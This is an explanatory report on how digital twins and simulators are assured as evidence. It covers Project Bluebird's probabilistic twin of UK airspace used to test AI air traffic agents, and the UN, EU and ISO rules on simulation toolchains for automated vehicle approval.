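The twins of the drone and the reactor each represent one machine. An air traffic controller manages a block of airspace containing many aircraft. Pilots follow the controller's instructions, but they respond at different speeds, and their aircraft climb and descend at different rates. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of one such block to train and test AI agents that issue these instructions. According to the University of Exeter, the £13.75 million project originally aimed to produce the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. NATS's *Project Bluebird* more modestly describes agents that could one day advise human controllers. Neither the twin nor the agents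 control real traffic.

The twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) write in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that it has 32 sectors, which the centre combines into between 5 and 15 groups as traffic changes. One controller normally gives the instructions in each group and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, which is 10 of the 100-foot flight levels controllers use to count height.

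The controller does not know an aircraft's weight, the exact wind it will meet or how quickly its crew will respond. An agent trained on a simulator without these uncertainties could learn to rely on every aircraft descending the same way. Pepper and colleagues therefore made the twin probabilistic, so that the same instruction can produce different flights.

### How the twin generates a descent

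The physical part of the twin is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. BADA treats a climb or descent as an exchange of energy. Without a small correction for temperature, its equation is

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed × *f* / weight

where *f* is the share of the energy that goes into changing height instead of speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative.

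BADA has one set of values for each aircraft type, so it makes a single prediction for every Boeing 737-800 descending from a given height. The Bluebird team kept the equation but replaced some of its inputs with terms learned from past flights. These are airspeed and drag in a descent, and airspeed and thrust in a climb. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* gives the learned drag at height *h* as

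drag(*h*) = average drag(*h*) + *a*₁ × shape₁(*h*) + *a*₂ × shape₂(*h*) + …

The shapes are curves that account for most of the variation between recorded flights. One might add drag at every height, while another adds it high up and removes it lower down. Airspeed has a similar formula. For each new aircraft, the twin draws all the coefficients together from a multidimensional bell curve fitted to past flights of that aircraft type. Drawing them together avoids unrealistic combinations, as it did for the virtual diabetes patients.

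Small differences in drag can significantly change how fast an aircraft descends. Suppose an aircraft descends at 2,000 feet a minute with 5 kilonewtons of thrust and 35 kilonewtons of drag. If its drag is 10% higher, drag exceeds thrust by 33.5 kilonewtons instead of 30, and at the same speed the aircraft descends about 230 feet a minute faster. After just over four minutes, it is 1,000 feet lower than expected.

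BADA's energy equation keeps the generated flights physically plausible, but the learned terms reflect the flights the team chose. The training data came from July to September 2019 and included only descents faster than 500 feet a minute, the minimum rate in UK airspace. The team also aims to exclude emergency, military and police flights. Few or no recorded flights have very unusual descents, so the chance that the twin generates one depends heavily on the shape of the fitted bell curve.

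The learned drag may also differ from an aircraft's true drag, since it has to compensate for a wrong weight or engine setting. This is another case of model discrepancy, and it could cause errors if airlines changed how they flew their descents. The twin does not yet use live radar to detect when an aircraft is descending slowly, which limits its short-term predictions for individual flights.

### Recorded traffic around a simulated sector

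NATS has records of over 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans and controllers' instructions. A user sets up a test by choosing one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft passes into the control of a simulated sector, the trajectory model takes over its motion and the agent gives it instructions. The aircraft stays simulated until it leaves the airspace. The agent can see a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft. A simple pilot model adds delays and can be set to misinterpret an instruction.

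The simulated sector is a closed loop, but the replayed traffic cannot react to the agent. Suppose the agent hands over an aircraft three minutes late. A real controller in the next sector might move other aircraft to make room, but the replayed aircraft would still follow their recorded paths. The test could then show a conflict real controllers would have prevented, or miss the extra work the agent would have caused them.

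People can control the neighbouring sectors instead. In an early trial described by Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*, an agent controlled historical traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the traffic above that band. The controllers' comments also helped the team correct errors in the twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

The twin does not support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect at a later point on the route. It treats an instruction to fly faster or slower than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. NATS's system can wrongly log "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team uses radar to measure how long the real pilot waited, then corrects the label.

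### Checks against real descents

Pepper and colleagues tested the trajectory model on descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Descent is the hardest phase to model because it depends strongly on local procedures and airline practice. They used two measures of the distance between distributions to compare generated descents with real ones held out of training.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, at any moment, between the shares of real and generated flights that have finished descending. For the time to reach the bottom of the descent, it was 0.158, so at some moment the two shares differed by 15.8 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds. With equal numbers of real and generated flights, this is the average absolute difference in time when each set is sorted from fastest to slowest and the flights are paired in order.

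The measures respond to different errors. If real descent times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 75 seconds, a twin that makes every descent 30 seconds too long has a Wasserstein distance of 30 seconds and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.16. Another twin might reproduce 95 descents in 100 perfectly but add ten minutes to each of the slowest five. Its Wasserstein distance is also 30 seconds, but its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.05. A controller would probably find the second twin's errors more dangerous.

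Both measures can overlook rare events. If one real descent in 10,000 is an emergency dive and the twin never generates one, the omission adds at most 0.0001 to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A match in descent times also doesn't show that the twin models pairs of aircraft correctly. Two aircraft that meet the same unexpected wind may both arrive late and keep their spacing, while independent delays could bring them closer together.

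There is no obvious pass mark either. With about 150 flights in each set, a standard statistical test would already reject the hypothesis that two distributions 0.158 apart are identical. With thousands of flights, it would detect much smaller differences, including ones that no controller would notice. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference matters for a particular use.

To compare the twin more directly with BADA, the team ran it with average values in place of random ones and used both to predict the flights of one week in July 2019. For descending 737-800s, the twin's average error in airspeed was 16.77 knots, 27% smaller than BADA's 22.95. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, 44% smaller than BADA's 1,009.

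The improvement is useful, but the remaining error is large for a controller. An error of 566 feet a minute amounts to only 57 feet between two radar updates, but it would reach 1,000 feet in under two minutes if it persisted. The test week falls within the period that supplied the training data, so the model may have learned from some of the same flights. The test also could not show how well the model works in winter or after a change in procedures.

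### Training exercises and the half-separation thresholds

The twin also reproduces the simulator that NATS uses to train new controllers, using a separate trajectory model that imitates the simulator's aircraft instead of real ones. To check this model, the team took records of 31 exercises, each of which trainees had run 32 times. They gave the twin the same starting positions and instructions, then compared its aircraft positions with the recorded ones at six-second intervals.

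College instructors suggested that errors of up to 5 flight levels vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits. These paired tests compare two simulators, so they provide no evidence about real aircraft.

The limits are half the separation minima. If two aircraft are really 5 nautical miles apart and the twin moves each 2.5 miles towards the other, they will collide in the simulation unless their heights differ. Two errors of 5 flight levels can also eliminate the whole vertical minimum. The limits therefore allow errors that could create or remove a conflict, even if such a pair of errors is improbable.

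The average errors were much smaller than that, but they can hide large errors in individual aircraft. An aircraft that strays 5 miles from its recorded path for 3 minutes of a 30-minute exercise, and otherwise follows it perfectly, has an average error of only half a mile. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report how many aircraft stayed within the limits in the three exams that they used to test agents:

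| Exam | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The third exam had the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits. Conflicts also involve pairs of aircraft, so if 7.9% of aircraft are outside the limits and scattered at random, about 15% of pairs include at least one of them.

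The team checked these aircraft by hand to confirm that their errors had not added or removed a conflict. This check is sensible for three exams that specialists designed around known conflicts, but it would be impractical for the thousands of hours of simulation that reinforcement learning requires, where nobody has listed the conflicts in advance.

### From the goal to the evidence

The Bluebird team organises such checks in an assurance case. This has the same structure as a safety case, but its main claim can concern something other than safety. Here, the claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, which are training and testing AI agents. The team first defines the terms in that claim, including the airspace and the uses. It then divides the argument into four strategies, covering the data, the virtual airspace, the trajectory model and the connection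 to AI agents. One branch, simplified, runs as follows:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Strategy | Argue from the accuracy of the trajectory model |
| Claim | The model represents uncertainty well enough |
| Narrower claim | It reproduces the variation among descending 737-800s |
| Evidence | Statistical distances for airspeed, rate of descent and time to the bottom |
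| Assumption | No fixed distance counts as a failure |
| Justification | BADA makes only one prediction, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for variation |

The layout makes gaps easy to find. In this branch, the evidence has no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 31.8 seconds supports the claim or undermines it. For now, the team checks whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. It also plans to check calibration by testing whether the twin's 95% ranges contain the real outcome 95% of the time. A certifier would find the calibration result easier to interpret.

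Each strategy also depends on the one before. The team judges the trajectory model against replayed flights, those flights against cleaned data, and the cleaned data against the real world. A mislabelled descent instruction could therefore make a good trajectory model look bad, or lead the team to adjust the model to fit an error in the data.

The virtual airspace branch includes a large language model that turns written requests into traffic scenarios. The team set a pass mark of 100% for basic requests, such as a given number of aircraft and routes, and GPT-5 met it after automatic feedback on its errors. This shows that the scenarios match the requests, but establishing that they resemble real traffic requires a comparison with real data.

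*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* states, "we do not yet claim that our Digital Twin has been assured". It describes the case as a map of the evidence the team still has to produce and the thresholds this evidence must meet. Operational use would need a wider case, with stricter thresholds and a search for ways the system can fail. Pepper and colleagues leave a full treatment of rare events, such as radio failures and aircraft entering controlled airspace without permission, to future work. Users can set up some of these events by hand, but the twin cannot yet generate them automatically.

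It remains unsettled whether assuring the twin and the agent separately is enough, because together they might behave in ways that neither shows alone. For example, an agent can plan with the twin's own trajectory model. If that model makes descents too fast, the agent plans for fast descents and the simulated aircraft descend just as fast, so the plan works in the twin but could fail with real aircraft. Testing the agent inside the twin would not reveal this error, and testing the twin by itself would not show how much the agent relied on it.

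### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Regulators have issued guidance on these questions but have not set out a complete route to approval. The Bluebird team relies mainly on a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA does not regulate air traffic control in the UK, but the team expects the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to take a similar approach. In 2024, the CAA published *Building Trust in AI* and a response to AI-enabled automation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. Pepper and colleagues describe such documents as high-level principles, and found no detailed published standards for machine learning or digital twins in air traffic management.

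EASA classes AI systems as Level 1 if they assist people, Level 2 if they work with people as a team, and Level 3 if they act with little or no supervision. The concept paper's guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. The team places its agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions while a person may be able to override them. A tool that only displayed the twin's predictions to a controller would be Level 1.

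EASA proposes a W-shaped process for learned components. Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V, with requirements leading down to code and tests leading back up. The W adds steps for machine learning. Developers must document the model, keep separate data for training and testing, and check both the training and the finished model's behaviour on new data. They must also show that the data cover the operating domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check that each contains enough examples.

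The guidance also calls for a warning when conditions fall outside that domain. Bluebird's twin could alert an agent that its predictions were no longer reliable, and the agent could then hand control back to a human controller. This handover would need its own tests, because the human controller might have to take over many aircraft at once in unfamiliar conditions.

The team wants to improve the twin by using live radar to adjust its predictions for each aircraft, but this could make approval harder. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration both regard this kind of real-time learning as incompatible with current certification. The bounded updates described earlier might be a compromise.

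### AI agents in the trainee controllers' exam

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on exams from the five-month basic course that NATS gives new controllers. The course uses a fictional sector called Medway and meets requirements set by the CAA. The team left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake, and assessed the other four competencies.

The agent Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust each aircraft's planned route and heights. Each agent took three 30-minute exams while instructors watched and graded it. A separate assessor then read the instructors' reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory.

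| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In January, Hawk failed to get some aircraft to the heights agreed with neighbouring sectors. The developers used the assessors' written comments to improve its rules, so that it detected conflicts earlier and gave these heights more priority. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed height. If the August exams were the same as January's, they were a less independent test, because the developers had already used feedback on them. Hawk still failed in August because a trainee must be satisfactory in every competency.

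Hawk failed on safety even though no aircraft lost separation. The college teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another's path. The controller can clear it to a height 1,000 feet below the other, where it will level off safely even if the radio fails. A controller who clears it higher and plans to turn it away later relies on being able to give that instruction in time. In Hawk's assessments, the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

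Hawk never lost separation between aircraft in 90 minutes, but at 95% confidence that only puts the upper limit on the rate at about two losses an hour. The assessor applied a stricter standard than counting losses and found seven specific errors for the developers to study. This standard also covers some rare events without simulating them, since separation that has been correctly ensured should survive a radio failure. That depends on aircraft following their last instruction, so the standard would not cover a pilot who misheard it.

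The twin calculates a similar measure automatically. It predicts each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether separation would hold without further instructions. If this measure closely matched the assessors' judgments, the team could apply it to far more traffic than people could watch, but any error in the margins would then affect every result.

The human grades also vary. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recordings of trainees or agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This was well above chance, and instructors were about as consistent with agents as with trainees. But an agent near the pass mark could get a different grade from another instructor, which is one reason for having a separate assessor.

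Computing speed also affected the results. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon said the team had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, but this does not speed up the agent's calculations.

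Other agents are in development, including some that use reinforcement learning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes to test another agent in the same framework and to assess how well people can interpret its decisions. An agent that fully passed would only match a trainee ready for the next stage of training.

### Plans for a live shadow trial

The exams use invented traffic in an invented sector. Karp and Iannotta describe a plan for a live shadow trial in 2026, in which an agent would receive current flight data and instruct digital copies of the aircraft. The team would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only from the real airspace to the twin, so the agent could not affect a real flight. In Kritzinger's terms, this one-way flow would make the twin a digital shadow.

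The Bluebird team still listed the trial as an aim in early 2026, after gaining access to a live data feed. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports on the project's progress without mentioning a shadow trial.

Such a trial would test the agent on current traffic, but its results could no longer be compared directly with reality once the agent disagreed with the human controller. If the agent turns an aircraft left and the controller leaves it on course, no radar track exists for the left turn, so the twin has to simulate the outcome. Any difference in delay or fuel use could come from the agent's decisions or from errors in the twin. The team could reduce this problem by also running the human controller's instructions through the twin, which already supports simulated flights with recorded instructions. Both sets of results would then come from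 the same trajectory model, although its errors might still favour the agent or the human.

NATS has already used the twin for less critical tasks. In autumn 2025 it used a version of the twin to assess applicants for trainee controller roles (NATS, 2026). The company said the results would become clearer once those candidates had gone through training. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) uses the twin's range of possible climbs and descents to identify which aircraft a controller needs to consider together. The researchers asked controllers to judge the tool's choices in 50 static traffic samples. Outside researchers can now run their own tests on *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, which the project is also using for a competition between AI agents.

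## How a driving simulator qualifies as evidence for vehicle approval

Vehicle regulators have gone further than aviation regulators in writing rules for simulated evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, which do all the driving under stated conditions. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that each kind of test is credible.

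Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car that drives itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and wants to use simulation to show that the car copes when another vehicle cuts in closely ahead. Its simulation toolchain includes models of other drivers, the cameras and radar, and the car's tyres, brakes and steering, as well as a program that sets up traffic situations. Most of the tests are software-in-the-loop, meaning that the real driving software runs in the simulation on an ordinary computer. The toolchain is not a digital twin, because it represents a type of car and receives no live data from any particular one.

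### The legal status of the two rules

Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that there are two sets of rules because there are two agreements with different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China, which have not joined the earlier one. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

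In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. That period ends on 30 January 2027, and the regulation would enter into force on the day it is adopted. It would not bind countries that had objected, and countries that agree with it can still choose not to apply it from that date. Some summer reports, such as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), predicted that the new rules would take effect within about a month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

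The global technical regulation needed no such waiting period. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established it by consensus on 24 June, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Canada must develop national rules that include all or part of it, according to Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems*. China's representative said in a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that China is preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions. The law firm Sidley thought in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though it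 might still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

### From lane keeping to the whole drive

The method grew out of narrower rules such as UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The regulation lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track. They have to show the tool's scope, its validity for the situation concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

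The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended approval to driverless vehicles and expanded that brief requirement into a full credibility assessment. The European Union's published text of UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, contains a similar annex. In July 2024, UN experts began turning their guidelines on automated driving into credibility provisions for the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024).

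The EU amended its 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and left the criteria for simulation toolchains unchanged. Under the original scheme, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift that limit for cars that park themselves in designated areas at no more than 30 km/h. It also added requirements and test scenarios for these cars, such as stopping for a small object at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests. In the annex on assessment, the amendment replaced only a diagram and a paragraph on how manufacturers manage safety with their suppliers.

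### How the tests, safety case and audit fit together

The new UN rules require the manufacturer to show in a safety case that the automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also include general requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but set no maximum crash rate.

For the motorway car, one claim might be that it avoids a collision in every cut-in that a careful driver could handle. A cut-in varies with the car's speed, the other vehicle's speed, the gap between them and the time the manoeuvre takes. Ten values of each give 10,000 combinations. A team could run perhaps 40 of them on a test track, and all of them overnight in a simulator. The 40 track runs test the car, and comparing each one with a simulation of the same cut-in also tests the simulator. Drives on public roads can reveal situations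 that neither the track team nor the simulation team thought of, such as a lorry that starts to cut in and then returns to its lane.

The authority examines the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, with procedures and responsibilities that cover development, production and use, and the system must undergo periodic audits. Sidley notes that authorities can also ask for demonstrations or further tests when they doubt the evidence. If the simulator's results are least certain for cut-ins on wet roads, the authority could ask the manufacturer to repeat some of those on a track.

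After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the permitted conditions among the events it must report. It must report critical events promptly, with a follow-up within 30 days where required, and report on safety performance every year. These reports can expose errors in the toolchain. If a real car brakes half a second later in a cut-in than the simulated one did, the manufacturer must find out whether other passes in simulation depended on the same mistake.

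Finding such errors by waiting for collisions would be slow, so regulators are also looking for earlier signs. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of simple warning measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is useful for choosing which recordings to inspect, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still come from normal driving.

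The EU's 2022 regulation suggests an overall target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, stress that this is only an example and that manufacturers can justify other measures. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. The credibility of the simulation toolchain therefore matters a great deal, although estimating the rate of such rare crashes from simulation needs further methods.

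### What the manufacturer must show about a toolchain

The simulation company rFpro reports in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to describe each toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Manufacturers also had to estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The EU's 2022 regulation uses closely related criteria and also requires records of the data and evidence of the team's expertise.

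| Subject | What the manufacturer has to explain | For the motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which claims the toolchain supports, and in which conditions | Cut-ins on dry and wet motorways at 60 to 130 km/h |
| Limitations and assumptions | What the models omit or simplify | No snow; other drivers never brake without reason |
| Data | Where the inputs came from and how good they are | Tyre measurements, with the date and the tyre model |
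| Staff | Who built and used the toolchain, and what they know | Training records for the engineers who choose the scenarios |
| Verification | Whether the code solves its equations correctly | Halving the time step changes the braking distance by less than 5 cm |
| Validation | How closely the results match real tests | The 40 paired cut-ins |
| Uncertainty | How wrong an untested result could be | A range for the gap between the two vehicles |

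The examples in the last column are invented. The entries on training and record-keeping can determine whether the results are meaningful. If an engineer runs the wet-road scenarios with the file for dry tyres, all the results will be too optimistic, however accurate both tyre models are. Comparing the simulator with the track would not reveal the mistake unless someone happened to repeat one of the affected runs. Training records and a log of which file each run used make the mistake less likely and easier to trace.

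An amendment of 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, made the duty to document scope and limits more explicit. It added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Documenting each one matters because manufacturers often use several. The motorway car's maker might run millions of tests on a fast simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby vehicles, and a few thousand on a slower one that produces camera images. Clean runs on the fast simulator are no evidence that the car can see a grey van in fog, and the safety case should not count them towards that claim.

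A list of limitations also shows the authority where to ask for real tests. But manufacturers can only list the limitations they know about, which might not include something like the air in the cooling pump's pipes.

### Turning a comparison into a safety margin

Suppose a manufacturer compares 20 cut-ins on the track with the same 20 in simulation, and measures the smallest gap between the two vehicles in each. On average, the simulated gap is 0.4 metres larger than the real one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. For a cut-in that nobody tested on the track, the simulator predicts a smallest gap of 0.9 metres.

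The simulated car passed because it did not hit anything. After correcting for the average error, the expected gap is 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve and this cut-in resembles the other 20, there is about a 5% chance that the error exceeds 0.9 metres and the real car collides. The manufacturer could therefore accept only simulated gaps above 1 metre, which reduces the chance of a collision at that limit to about 1 in 40. To reduce it to one in a million, the limit would have to be about 1.8 metres.

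That last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, and 20 runs provide very little evidence about errors so far from the average. The runs also don't help if the new cut-in differs from the tested ones in some important way. The UN has not yet settled how large a margin to require or who should choose it.

### Matching simulated and real runs

Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, tried to validate a toolchain of this kind. They designed a set of representative scenarios, ran them with a real vehicle on a test track, repeated them in simulation, and used two measures to judge how closely the simulated runs correlated with the vehicle's logs. They describe the results as preliminary, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the procedure than as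 proof that the simulator is accurate.

Much of the difficulty lay in making the simulated run comparable to the track run. A test plan might require the other vehicle to cut in at 80 km/h, but on the track it might do so at 78 km/h and slightly late. A simulation that follows the plan will then differ from the track run even if all its models are perfect. Fei and colleagues therefore adjusted the parameters of the simulated scenario using data recorded on the track. This addresses the double validation problem that Wild and colleagues described.

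When engineers line up a simulated run with a real one, they have to align them by an input, such as the moment the other vehicle starts to cut in. Aligning them by the moment the car brakes would erase any error in the simulated braking time. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres a second and the simulated version brakes 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one. The two speed curves have the same shape, so shifting one by 0.2 seconds would make them match perfectly. But the shift would hide the extra 5 metres the real car travels before it brakes, which could decide whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

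A simulator's predictions can correlate perfectly with real measurements and still be wrong. If it always predicts a gap 2 metres larger than the real one, the correlation between the two gaps is 1. A manufacturer needs at least one measure of the error in metres or seconds, and has to look at the worst runs as well as the average.

### Carrying an error over to untested roads

A simulator's match with some track runs does not show how wrong it is elsewhere. Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2021 study involving the Technical University of Munich, *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (homologation means type approval). They used an existing approval rule for lane-keeping systems as their test case.

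They chose two separate sets of scenarios. They planned the validation set to cover the range of conditions as well as possible, and extracted the set for the approval decision from recorded driving data. In the validation set, they compared real and simulated lane keeping with a statistical measure, then used regression to model how the simulator's error varied with the conditions. They used this model to predict the simulator's error in the second set, then checked whether the car would cross the lane markings once that error was taken into account.

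A car's sideways acceleration in a bend increases with its speed and with the tightness of the bend. In an example with invented numbers, the real car runs 5 centimetres closer to the line than the simulator predicts at a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and 9 centimetres closer at 2. If the error keeps growing at the same rate, it will be 13 centimetres at 3. If the simulator predicts a clearance of 20 centimetres at 3, the corrected clearance is 7 centimetres, and the car passes.

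This assumes that the error keeps following the same trend. Suppose the steering motor reaches its limit at 2.5, and the simulator's steering model has no such limit. The real error at 3 could then be 30 centimetres, which would put the car 10 centimetres over the line. No statistical analysis of the first two points could reveal this. The same problem arises with Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's simple machine.

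The approach is still clearly better than treating a simulated pass as a real one. It makes the manufacturer state the simulator error it expects in each untested case, and another track run can prove that estimate wrong. It also shows where to test next. A single run at 3 would test the extrapolation directly, and if the approval scenarios all lay between tested conditions, the error model would only have to interpolate. For the motorway car, this would mean testing the fastest, closest and wettest cut-ins on the track first, as far as the drivers' safety allows.

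### An international standard for virtual test environments

Until October 2026 there was no international standard for judging whether a driving simulator was trustworthy. ISO (2026) gives 7 October as the publication date of ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment in open-loop and closed-loop configurations. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard because it requires less agreement among its members. ISO's abstract of the draft mentions model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop tests, and allows for hybrid tests that include real hardware or a whole vehicle.

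According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme works at three levels:

- **Performance** concerns how well the environment reproduces reality. For the motorway car, this would include the paired cut-ins.
- **Process** concerns how the developers built the environment, for example whether they tested each new version before releasing it.
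- **Usage** concerns how people use it, for example whether the engineers ran it only within its stated scope.

A simulator can do well at one level and badly at another. A carefully developed simulator with an outdated tyre model would do well on process but badly on performance. An accurate motorway simulator would fail on usage if engineers applied it to city junctions.

The standard does not cover assessing individual models, such as those of a sensor or of the car's motion. This leaves a gap, because errors in two models can cancel out. Suppose the real car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 6.25 metres per second every second, while the simulated car takes 0.5 seconds and slows by 7.14. From 20 metres per second, both stop in about 38 metres, even though the simulated reaction time and braking are both wrong.

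| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 38.0 m | 38.0 m |
| 36 m/s (about 130 km/h) | 114.5 m | 108.7 m |

At 72 km/h the two errors cancel, and the environment as a whole looks perfect. At 130 km/h the simulated car stops almost 6 metres too early, so a cut-in that ends safely in simulation could end in a collision on the road. Testing the reaction time and the brakes separately would have revealed both errors. A manufacturer that qualifies its environment under the ISO scheme therefore still needs either evidence for the models inside it or enough tests of the whole environment to rule out errors that cancel only at certain speeds.

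Meeting the standard also does not show that the driving system is safe, and it cannot replace meeting the requirements in Regulation 185. A manufacturer can use it to support the part of the safety case that concerns the toolchain, much as a laboratory's accreditation gives a doctor reason to trust a blood test, though the doctor must still decide whether the patient is healthy.

### Does the assessment measure accuracy or process?

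A sceptic could argue that a credibility assessment mostly measures how well a manufacturer documents its work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Most of the subjects in the table above concern documents, people and procedures. Neither the EU's regulation nor the published summaries of the UN rules give a maximum error for a toolchain. A manufacturer that explains a 0.4-metre error well could do better in an assessment than one that explains a 0.2-metre error badly.

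There is also some doubt about whether authorities will check everything the rules require. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listing requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision in its assessment section, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The UK asked whether to align that section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. A regulation that relies on assessors' judgement needs to be clear about what they should assess, although the UK's list does not show that the toolchain requirements are among those without an assessment provision.

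The counterargument is that the assessment includes accuracy, which depends on the process around it. Ciuffo and colleagues' guidance on the EU rules devotes about 11 of its 30 pages on toolchain credibility to validation, more than to any other subject. Manufacturers have to explain differences between simulated and real results, and the authority can demand more tests. A track comparison also covers only the runs driven for it. For the other 9,960 cut-ins, the authority has to rely on evidence about process, showing that the same version of the simulator produced the results with the right data.

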